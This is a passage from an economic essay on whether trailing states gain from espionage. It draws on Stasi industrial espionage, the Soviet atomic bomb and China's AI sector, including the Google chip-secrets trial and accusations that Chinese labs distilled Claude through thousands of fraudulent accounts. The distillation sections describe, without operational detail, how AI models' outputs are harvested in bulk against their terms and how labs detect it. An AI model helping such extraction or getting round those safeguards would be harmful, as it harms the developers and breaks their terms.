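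For each sector they calculated total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. The figures come from internal documents, many of them confidential. East German statistics have a poor reputation, but officials had less reason to falsify these documents than published ones.

They then checked whether a sector's gap with West Germany shrank more than usual in the three years after an unusually large inflow of stolen information. The comparison accounts for each sector's trend, changes that affected all sectors in the same years, patenting in both countries, and how far behind the sector was at the start. An additional 1.4 items of stolen information per million euros of output, a typical difference in the data, narrowed the gap by about 7% over three years.

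The Stasi did not choose its targets at random, which could distort this estimate. Espionage would look less useful than it was if the Stasi sent spies to sectors it expected to fall behind, and more useful if it favoured sectors that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only differences in espionage that came from informants already in place in 1970, and again using cases where productive informants suddenly stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. The first method gave an effect about a third larger than the original estimate, and the second about two and a half times as large. They also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries that never received the stolen information, and found no similar narrowing of the gap.

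Almost all of the effect came from faster growth in East Germany. West German productivity did not suffer, whereas the American firms that Kao and Tadepalli studied lost much of their revenue after a theft. The difference probably arises because East and West German firms sold to largely separate markets, so a West German firm lost few customers when an East German firm copied its product.

### A small advantage that kept fading

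The estimates in the working paper show why an effect of 7% in three years did not close much of the gap over two decades.

With an average inflow of about 1.5 items per million euros of output, espionage added roughly 4% to East German productivity every three years. But about half of any advantage disappeared over the following three years, because sectors that had moved closer to West Germany then grew more slowly. The advantage stops growing when each new gain only replaces what fades:

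4% / 0.5 = 8%

As in the lag formula, a steady flow of secrets leads to an advantage that stays constant. The loss of domestic inventions reduces the 8% to about 6%. Glitz and Meyersson find the same figure when they simulate East German industry without espionage.

The table gives West German productivity as a multiple of East German productivity, using the simulation in the working paper:

| | 1972 | 1989 | 1989 without espionage |
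|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 sectors | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Computers, electronics and office machines | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

Across industry, the gap narrowed slightly, and without espionage it would have ended up about where it started. Electronics received more stolen information than any other sector, but the gap there still widened, and espionage only slowed the decline.

The estimate grew as the study was revised. The 2017 version implies that the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been about 6% lower without espionage. A later working-paper version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* estimates that the gap would have been 9.5% larger, and the published article estimates that the ratio would have been 13.3% lower. Using the published estimate, the table's figure for West German productivity without espionage would rise from 3.1 to 3.3 times the East German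 level. By that estimate, espionage turned a widening gap into a slightly narrowing one, but East German industry was still only about a third as productive as West German industry.

### Which sectors and secrets mattered

Stolen information helped most where East Germany was already close to the West German level. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of the initial gap. An extra item of stolen information per million euros of output had about six times as much effect in the group with the smallest gap as in the group with the second largest. They found no clear effect in the group with the largest gap.

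The lag formula predicts the opposite, since a state that is further behind has more to copy. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers in the more advanced sectors were better able to use what they received. Diminishing returns might also explain part of the pattern, because electronics was far behind and already received a very large amount of stolen information.

Most of the stolen items seem to have made no difference. From 1980 the Stasi graded the information it received, and only 2.8% of the graded items earned the top mark, "very valuable". Those few had by far the largest effect on productivity. The two grades below, which covered about 90% of graded items, had no detectable effect. (Items with low marks also appeared to help, which is odd and suggests that the grades were an imperfect guide.)

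The average return on espionage is a poor guide to what a larger service would achieve. East Germany might have gained a lot if additional informants had supplied more top-grade secrets, but it would have gained almost nothing from more of the ordinary material that already filled its files. The typical informant supplied four items, while the most prolific one, at the East German embassy in Washington, supplied 5,344.

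### Fewer inventions at home

Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the working paper, each additional item per million euros of output reduced East German patent applications by 0.115 per million euros over the next three years. The average was about 0.31, so the estimate implies that patenting would have been roughly 50% higher without espionage. This result is less certain than the one for productivity. By the stricter of two statistical tests, an effect this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

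By these estimates, the lost inventions cancelled about a quarter of East Germany's productivity gains from theft. East Germany therefore gained overall, at least while it kept obtaining secrets. But the effect of the lost inventions is hard to estimate, because the data show only a weak link between East German patents and later productivity.

Fewer patents do not necessarily mean less spending on research, because an engineer who spends a year working out how a Western machine was built has nothing new to patent. Hünermund and Hipp (2024) note in *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* that by 1990 East Germany had a larger share of its workforce in research and development than West Germany. The state had apparently kept its researchers but assigned many of them to copy existing technology.

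The Stasi's department for science and technology had only about 260 full-time staff at the end of 1988, so it cannot have taken many people away from the laboratories. Most of the resources that moved from research to espionage were probably the hours researchers spent testing, adapting and reproducing what the spies delivered, which a budget that counted only the spies would leave out.

In a *Science* article that OODA Loop reprinted in part, Meyersson calls espionage "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader". The historian Kristie Macrakis, who spent more than a decade studying Stasi databases, goes further in the same article, arguing that easy access to secrets discouraged investment in research and that this hurt East Germany when it tried to master advanced computing.

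Reunification in 1990 ended the supply of stolen secrets, which allows a partial test of whether copying had ruined East German researchers as inventors. If so, those in the most heavily targeted fields should have done worst afterwards. Hünermund and Hipp traced 25,218 East German inventors and found that only 6.7% continued to patent in reunified Germany, but a typical increase in the stolen information a field received was associated with a rate about 0.6 percentage points higher. Familiarity with Western technology may have made these inventors more attractive to employers. The sample includes only people who were still patenting in 1989 or 1990, so it leaves out anyone who had already switched from inventing to copying.

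### Whether East Germany could use what it stole

East Germany's reported spending on espionage was far smaller than the estimated gain. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch told a parliamentary committee that the branch's annual operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that espionage was worth about 7.3 billion West German marks to East German industry in 1988. They advise caution about the budget figures, and the comparison sets one year's spending against the benefit of nearly two decades of theft. The budget also would not include what factories spent on copying the technology.

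Zatlin (2008), in *Out of Sight*, is much more pessimistic. He follows Gerhardt Ronneberger, an electronics salesman whom the Stasi recruited in 1965 and who later obtained chip designs from Japan's Toshiba. Zatlin argues that even Ronneberger's greatest successes hardly mattered, because East German industry could not use what he obtained and the technological gap did not narrow.

In 1985, Ronneberger negotiated to buy about 50,000 memory chips from a South Korean manufacturer, which asked for about half of what it cost East Germany to make them. The manufacturer agreed to print an East German company's name on the chips. A colleague of Ronneberger's blurted out that the main purpose was to save face before the Politburo, the country's ruling committee.

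Relabelled imports of this kind could have made East German electronics look more productive than it was, but they are unlikely to explain Glitz and Meyersson's main result, because their estimate falls only slightly when they leave out the electronics sector. Zatlin writes mostly about electronics, and Glitz and Meyersson also find that the gap grew in that sector. They disagree about whether it would have grown even faster without the spies, and one man's career is not enough evidence to settle that question.

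Copying Western computer technology worked for East Germany at first, but later stopped working. By 1970, East German engineers had acquired and reverse engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including models of the IBM 360, a leading mainframe of the 1960s. By 1973, the state-owned company Robotron was producing 80 to 100 computers a year. In the 1980s, East Germany tried to repeat this success with a one-megabit memory chip. The optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples in November 1986, but a source didn't deliver the technology until September 1988. Macrakis says this effort required far more spying and embargoed equipment than earlier ones, and calls the result a fiasco.

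East Germany's spies spoke the same language as their West German targets and often had family there, which made stealing easier. Western export controls made it hard for East Germany to buy technology, which made stealing more attractive. A modern government with worse access to its rival, or better access to legal imports, could expect to gain less from theft.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project* (2019). The bomb was a copy of the American plutonium weapon. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study posted on an online forum, compiles historians' findings on the spies' contribution.

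Two spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, each gave Soviet intelligence the bomb's design. Other material covered uranium separation, the layout of an American enrichment plant and a Canadian reactor. One batch in September 1944 ran to about 3,000 pages, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, which covers Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb. A physicist who joined the Soviet office for atomic intelligence after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes. Fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees were Soviet spies.

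Spying did not spare the Soviet Union the largest part of the work of building an atomic bomb. Most of the Manhattan Project's effort had gone into producing the nuclear material, which spies could not steal in any useful quantity. One spy supplied a sample of enriched uranium, but it weighed 162 millionths of a gram. The Soviet government had to produce its own plutonium, and it drafted thousands of engineers and workers to build the bomb.

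The bomb design was more like a stolen research method than stolen model weights, because the Soviet Union still had to complete the most expensive step.

Spying does not seem to have led the Soviet Union to cut its nuclear research. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* is a standard history of the programme, writes that Soviet scientists could make good use of the intelligence because they were already so advanced. By 1941 they had gone a long way towards working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction. Theft complemented Soviet research, whereas in East Germany it seems to have replaced some domestic invention. The spies did influence what Soviet scientists worked on, since Stalin decided to follow the American path as closely as possible.

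Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built an atomic bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. It would then have been five and a half to seven and a half years behind the United States instead of about four, so by his estimate espionage shortened the lag by between a quarter and a little under a half. This is a historian's judgment rather than a calculation like Glitz and Meyersson's, and it can't be tested.

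Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, doubts that the spies saved any time. Soviet scientists put a great deal of work into checking and rechecking what they received, partly because it might have been American disinformation. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* sides with Holloway because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. That seems right, although a design from a source that might be lying is less useful than one from a colleague.

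Gordin does accept that the stolen information removed much of the uncertainty. The leaders of the Soviet programme had reason to fear execution if the first test failed, so a design that had already worked was their safest choice. In the earlier example of a single attempt at theft, stealing was riskier than research. Once a theft has succeeded, copying is the safer option, and a cautious government may prefer it even if its own scientists could do better.

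American knowledge also reached Moscow through open publication. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. It left out many technical details, but Soviet engineers used it as a guide to the problems they would have to solve. The report may therefore account for some of the time saved that Holloway attributes to intelligence.

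The spies' material was especially useful because the United States and its Western allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. With the poorer ore that remained, a uranium bomb would have been slow and expensive to make. Information about the plutonium route helped the Soviet Union get around the shortage. The ore controls would probably have delayed the Soviet Union longer if the United States had also kept the design secret.

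The Soviet nuclear test in 1949 ended the American monopoly but did not bring the Soviet Union level with the United States, since it had only reproduced a weapon from 1945. Even so, the bomb influenced Stalin's decision about Korea. In 1948 he had refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he believed Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the United States from intervening. If the Soviet Union had built the bomb two years later, the Korean War might have started later or not at all.

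## How trailing states have pursued AI since 2023

China is the main state trailing the United States in AI. No record like the Stasi's log has surfaced for China, so the public evidence about what technology it takes comes from one criminal trial and many accusations. The evidence about what it produces is much better because Chinese companies publish many of their models and research methods.

### The theft at Google

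Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. They would have helped someone build the computing systems for training a model, but the trade secrets in the case did not include any model's weights.

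While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In his application to a government programme in Shanghai that recruits skilled people, he wrote that he planned to help China bring its computing infrastructure up to the international level.

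In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven counts of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled that prosecutors had not proved this and threw out all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Chhabria called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

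Ding's lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day short of a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing.

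In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in start-ups. It accuses all five of taking part in or supporting the theft. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them. Officials can impose such sanctions without meeting the standard of proof that Chhabria applied, so the sanctions do not prove the claim of a link to the Chinese state, which failed in court.

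The court found that an employee stole from his employer while setting up his own business. This is poor evidence that the Chinese government moved resources from research to espionage. But a government can encourage such thefts without ordering them. A recruitment programme that pays engineers to come to China rewards them for what they know, and may also reward them for bringing files taken from their employers. In a state budget, this money would look like research spending.

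### The accusations of distillation

Most of the other accusations concern distillation. A company can distil a rival's model without breaking into anything, because the rival sells access to the model's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and the practice is not illegal, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes. The American companies complain that Chinese rivals collect outputs in bulk, under false identities and against the terms of service.

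The suspicion dates from early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with American ones at what looked like a fraction of the cost. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In a partial answer published in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they had trained the underlying model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added text from other models, although some of the pages contained answers that OpenAI's models had written.

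Anthropic made the first detailed accusation in February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, using new and better-hidden methods.

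Anthropic traced the accounts through request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also detected a campaign by MiniMax while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. That switch is consistent with MiniMax understanding that a copy goes out of date as the leader advances.

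These accusations are fairly specific, but only Anthropic can check the records behind them, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips and uses the accusations to argue for them.

In September Anthropic published larger figures, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports. The periods differ, so the last column gives a rough daily average:

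| Company | Exchanges with Claude (more than) | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's exchanges over two weeks in July came to about 80 times the total that Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Distillation may have increased greatly, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. The same uncertainty applies to the figures for Alibaba. In June, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to two senators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The later count, which covers a partly overlapping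 period, is five times as high.

The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much a company learned from them. Similarly, most items in the Stasi's files seem to have made no difference to East German industry. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges included requests for Claude to write out its reasoning and grade answers, which could be far more useful per exchange than ordinary coding help.

The US government has made the same accusation in stronger terms. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but named no company. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as writing that distillation formed "the core—not merely a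 supplement" of these companies' strategy. Three weeks later OpenAI accused Moonshot of widespread distillation.

The agencies wrote only that the companies had probably acted with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Even if the government knew what the companies were doing and allowed it, it did not necessarily fund or order it.

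### What the accused replied

China's Ministry of Commerce called the September accusations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, add that the agencies provided no evidence. They write for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, but their objection has merit. The agencies listed which American models each company had allegedly targeted, but outsiders cannot verify the allegations from that list.

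When American officials accused Moonshot in July of building its model Kimi K3 on stolen technology, some independent researchers were also sceptical. They replied that nobody had produced evidence of distillation, and some pointed to technical innovations in the model (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Those innovations don't rule out distillation, since a company can do both. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told O'Brien that separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

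Several Chinese companies probably collected outputs from American models on a large scale. Two competing American laboratories and three government agencies have accused them of it, and the Chinese ministry's main defence is that everyone does it. There is little public evidence of how much the companies gained. Kratsios wrote that distilled models do not reproduce the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

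### No confirmed theft of weights

Kratsios's memo is about distillation, but that newspaper also described it as an account of foreigners breaking into American networks to extract models, which sounds like the theft of weights. Neither the laboratories' accusations nor the September advisory is based on a theft of weights, and no court, government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights.

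Weights have leaked without any known help from a state. In 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model spread across the internet soon after the company began sharing them with outside researchers.

So far, there is no confirmed case in AI that matches the simple example of a single all-or-nothing theft, in which a stolen model replaces the thief's own. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a competent intelligence service would try to keep it secret and a laboratory that discovered it might have commercial reasons to keep quiet. The documented and alleged cases are closer to the version in which a state or company adds technology it takes from others to what it develops itself.

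### Borrowing and spying in the other direction

American companies also use Chinese technology. The San Francisco company Anysphere acknowledged in 2026 that the latest version of Cursor, its coding tool, was based on one of Moonshot's open models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes several other American products of this kind. Moonshot had released its model for others to build on, so none of this is theft. China's Ministry of Commerce also alleges that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

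The best-documented case of the US government spying on a Chinese technology company predates 2023 and does not involve AI. In 2014, the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers. *Der Spiegel* wrote that the agency had obtained the source code of some Huawei products. The NSA wanted to know whether Huawei had ties to the Chinese army, and it wanted to spy on other countries through the equipment Huawei sold them. Nothing in the documents suggested that it wanted to help American companies build better equipment.

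China has accused the United States of acts closer to economic espionage. In December 2024 its national computer emergency centre said it suspected an American intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from a Chinese institute that designs advanced materials, but it offered little evidence that outsiders could check. There is no documented case of the United States stealing AI technology from China, as one would expect if the leader has little to gain from stealing a rival's technology, especially when the rival gives so much of it away.

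### What China spends on its own AI

Chinese companies and the Chinese state have committed large sums to producing AI. In February 2025, Alibaba alone announced it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years. In January 2025, the state had set up a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) national AI investment fund. Local governments and state banks also finance AI, and nobody has a reliable total.

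China still spends far less on AI than the United States by one common measure, private investment in AI companies. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put this at $9.3 billion in China and $109.1 billion in the United States in 2024. The comparison understates China's spending because it leaves out state funds and what large companies like Alibaba spend internally.

China has plenty of AI researchers. EconoTimes cites figures from the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, showing that 41% of a sample of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States. In terms of the earlier models, China trails the United States mainly in computing power and money, and much less, if at all, in the number of skilled workers.

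Chinese companies have also published much of what they produce. DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 and of its reasoning model, R1, a month later, and described how it had trained both. It reported that the final training run for V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time, which it valued at about $5.6 million. DeepSeek stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for the cost of the whole model. It is therefore not a fair measure of what the model cost DeepSeek, or of what distillation might have saved it.

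Developers around the world use these models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese models handled more traffic than American ones for 19 weeks in a row up to early September 2026, according to Chen and Li. Its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and its customers may be unusually keen on cheap models.

Some of this work no longer depends on American chips. In 2025 Huawei's engineers reported that they had trained a large language model, Pangu Ultra, on about 8,000 of the company's own Ascend processors. That September, DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V3.2 model, which users could run on Huawei's chips from the first day.

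China resembles the states in the middle rows of the earlier budget table, which do a lot of research and also steal what they can. It looks very different from a state that has given up research for espionage.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. Gan's figure of 6 months, a judgment taken from the AI Futures Project, is close to this average.

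O'Brien reports that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI concluded in the spring of 2026 that the gap in performance between the two countries' top models had "effectively closed". This conflicts with Epoch AI's finding less than it seems to, because Stanford compared how well the models performed, while Epoch AI measured how long China took to reach each level. Two models can get nearly the same scores even if one came out half a year after the other, particularly on tests where the leader has little room left to improve.

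Both estimates cover only released models. If American laboratories wait longer than Chinese ones to release their best models, the real lag is longer. About half a year is probably still the best single guess, though a lag a few months shorter or longer would not be surprising.

### Whether China now takes more

American chip controls make Chinese research less productive. In the common-pool model, this gives China more reason to take American technology, and the timing roughly fits this prediction. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The American agencies date the distillation campaigns from late 2024. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs as China tried to offset the controls.

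Other things changed at the same time, though. In late 2024 OpenAI released its first model that reasons at length before answering, which gave rivals something new to copy. American companies also began trying much harder to detect distillation of their models.

The evidence fits less well with the rule derived from the lag formula, which implies that theft becomes less worthwhile as a state catches up. The reported volume of distillation rose in 2026 even though, by Stanford's account, the gap was closing. Distillation may itself have helped to close the gap. It may also have become cheap enough to be worthwhile even when the lag is short.

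This evidence does not show whether the *share* of resources going into appropriation has risen. Nobody has published figures for what the Chinese state spends on stealing AI technology or what Chinese companies spend on distilling American models, so the share cannot be calculated for any year. Spending on production has also grown quickly, so the share could have fallen even if the amount of distillation rose many times over.

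A rough calculation suggests that distillation costs little compared with Alibaba's planned investment. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per exchange with Claude, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba over three months would cost about $15 million. That is about a third of 1% of the roughly $4.4 billion that Alibaba plans to invest every three months. At a dollar per exchange, it would be about 3%. These figures exclude the engineers who choose the questions and the computing power used to train on the answers, which may well cost more than the exchanges.

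Those hidden costs are also hard to classify, because an engineer who trains a model partly on Claude's answers and partly on the company's own data is both producing and appropriating. The American agencies could be right that distillation is at the core of these companies' strategy even if it accounts for very little of their recorded spending, because a small expense can contribute a large part of the progress.

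Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and that export controls therefore limit copying as well as research. If a chip shortage reduced the return on both by the same proportion, it would not directly favour either one, but it would still favour copying indirectly by putting the trailing state further behind.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. The effect of these safeguards may provide better evidence of how much Chinese companies relied on distilling Claude. If distillation was central to their progress, their next models should fall further behind, unless they can get what they need from another American laboratory.

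## Should a trailing state move resources from AI research to espionage?

A trailing state should move money from AI research to espionage only if research is the least valuable thing it could give up. It may have more to gain from theft than a leader has, and theft may be worth the cost, but neither is enough to justify cutting research. Suppose $1 million of espionage brings a trailing state technology worth $800,000 and a leading state technology worth $100,000. The trailing state has more to gain, but neither should steal. If the technology were worth $3 million to the trailing state, it should steal, but it could take the money from its army or its roads instead of from research.

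The paradox of power applies most directly to the decision to cut research, because in Hirshleifer's model every unit of resources spent on taking comes out of production. The paradox is a result about the best way to divide a budget, so a trailing state that already spends the best amount on theft would lose by spending more, however far behind it is.

The case for cutting AI research to pay for espionage has five premises:

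1. The same budget pays for research and theft, so more of one means less of the other.
2. More spending on theft brings in more technology that the state can use.
3. That technology is worth more than the research the state gives up.
4. The leader's response does not cancel the gain.
5. The state has no cheaper way to get the same technology.

### Spies, chips and engineers

Intelligence officers and chips cannot replace each other, and espionage is far cheaper than computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of a single Chinese data centre at $6.4 billion. A hypothetical espionage programme with 1,000 staff, each costing $100,000 a year, would cost $100 million a year, less than 2% of that amount. A state could double such a programme with little effect on its computing power.

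Access to chips, rather than money, may be what limits research. In an analysis for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all described limited access to advanced chips as their major constraint. A laboratory that cannot buy more chips gains little from extra funding, so a government could move that money into espionage with little loss to research. That is a good reason to steal, but it has little to do with the paradox of power, because the state gives up hardly any production.

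But after the spying, someone has to work out what the stolen files mean and get them to run on different machines, and the best people for that job would otherwise be building the state's own models. In East Germany, most of the burden of theft probably fell on researchers rather than the Stasi. Distillation also needs the same chips as any other training. If a laboratory with 3,000 engineers assigns 300 of them to study and adapt stolen technology, its own research loses a tenth of its staff, regardless of how much the state spends on spies.

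So research and theft do compete for resources, mainly engineers and chips. A government can probably expand its intelligence service without hurting its laboratories, but having those laboratories absorb ever more stolen material would slow their own work.

### What a larger espionage budget would buy

A larger espionage budget brings in more usable technology only if the intelligence service still has good targets. The Stasi seems to have run short of them, since the great majority of the items it graded had no detectable effect on East German industry.

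Stealing model weights might be different, because one success delivers the whole model and a small operation may have almost no chance against a well-guarded laboratory. If the theft of weights is a decisive contest in this sense, extra spending brings increasing returns at first. But a state whose attempts keep failing cannot easily tell how close it is to success.

The best case for this premise comes from China's record. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, points out in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. It argues that repeatedly distilling American models and releasing copies explains such a steady lag better than independent innovation does.

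The lag formula shows why this is weak evidence. Each of these three states would stay 7 months behind a leader that gains 12 months a year:

| Months a year from research (h) | Copying rate (δ) | Long-run lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.71 | 7 months |
| 6 | 0.86 | 7 months |
| 12 | 0 | 7 months, if it starts there |

A steady lag is therefore consistent with a state copying everything, nothing, or anything in between. China's lag has not been very steady either, since Epoch AI's estimates range from 4 to 14 months. Even if distillation accounts for most of China's progress so far, a government deciding whether to expand it needs to know how much the next million exchanges would add, which is probably less than the first million did.

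### The computing gap

The value of a stolen model to the thief depends on the thief's computing power. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) uses satellite images and Epoch AI's industry data to estimate the capacity of the Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used the size and number of the cooling units to estimate how much electrical power the computers could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

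They estimated the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common measure of computing power, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

This compares two sites, not two countries. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and a country could have a lot of computing power without any single enormous site. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%, a ratio of nearly five to one.

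Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which neither satellite images of China nor a count of chips on Chinese soil would show. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that this rented capacity equals about a million H100s in 2026, roughly twelve times Horinger's capacity, and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

The gap in new chips is wider than the gap in installed ones. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much as the United States in 2026. Unless China imports or rents many more chips, it will probably fall further behind in computing power, even if its models do not.

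Theft can do little to relieve a shortage of chips, because each stolen chip adds only one to the supply. AI chips also need specialized fast memory, which Huawei struggles to obtain. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### What a stolen model is worth without chips

A computer has to use a model's weights in calculations for every word the model writes. One copy of a large model needs only a small cluster of chips, but a state that wants to serve millions of people or run thousands of copies at once needs data centres. If two states have the same model, the one with five times the computing power can run about five times as many copies.

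The thief also needs skilled engineers to adapt software that another laboratory wrote for its own machines. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Engineers also cannot learn from the weights how to train the next model.

It may seem to follow that a shortage of chips makes theft less attractive. But a state also needs chips to run the models it builds itself, and even more chips to train them. The earlier example of a single attempt at theft helps to separate these effects. In that example, the leader's model is worth 200, the trailing state can build one worth 100, and theft is the better choice if the leader's defence is below 100. The table shows how that limit changes when chips become scarce:

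| What the chip shortage does | Value of the stolen model | Value of a model from research alone | Theft is better if the leader's defence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Halves what the state can do with any model | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Halves only what research produces | 200 | 50 | 300 |
| Halves only what the state can do with the stolen model | 100 | 100 | 0 |

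If a state has too few chips to run many copies of any model, theft and research both lose value, and the choice between them stays the same. Theft becomes much more attractive if the shortage mainly limits training, but it is pointless if the state's chips can run its own models and not the leader's.

A shortage of computing power seems to limit research more than it limits the use of stolen weights, because a thief does not have to train the model. Software problems can make stolen weights harder to use, but good engineers can solve many of them. The effect on distillation is less clear, because the state still has to train a model on what it collects. The shortage could make stolen research methods more useful if they save computing power, or useless if they work only on an enormous cluster.

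Chip controls probably make stealing weights more attractive relative to doing research, even though they reduce what the trailing state can achieve with either. A leading state that restricts chips therefore has more reason to guard its weights.

### A rival with five times the resources

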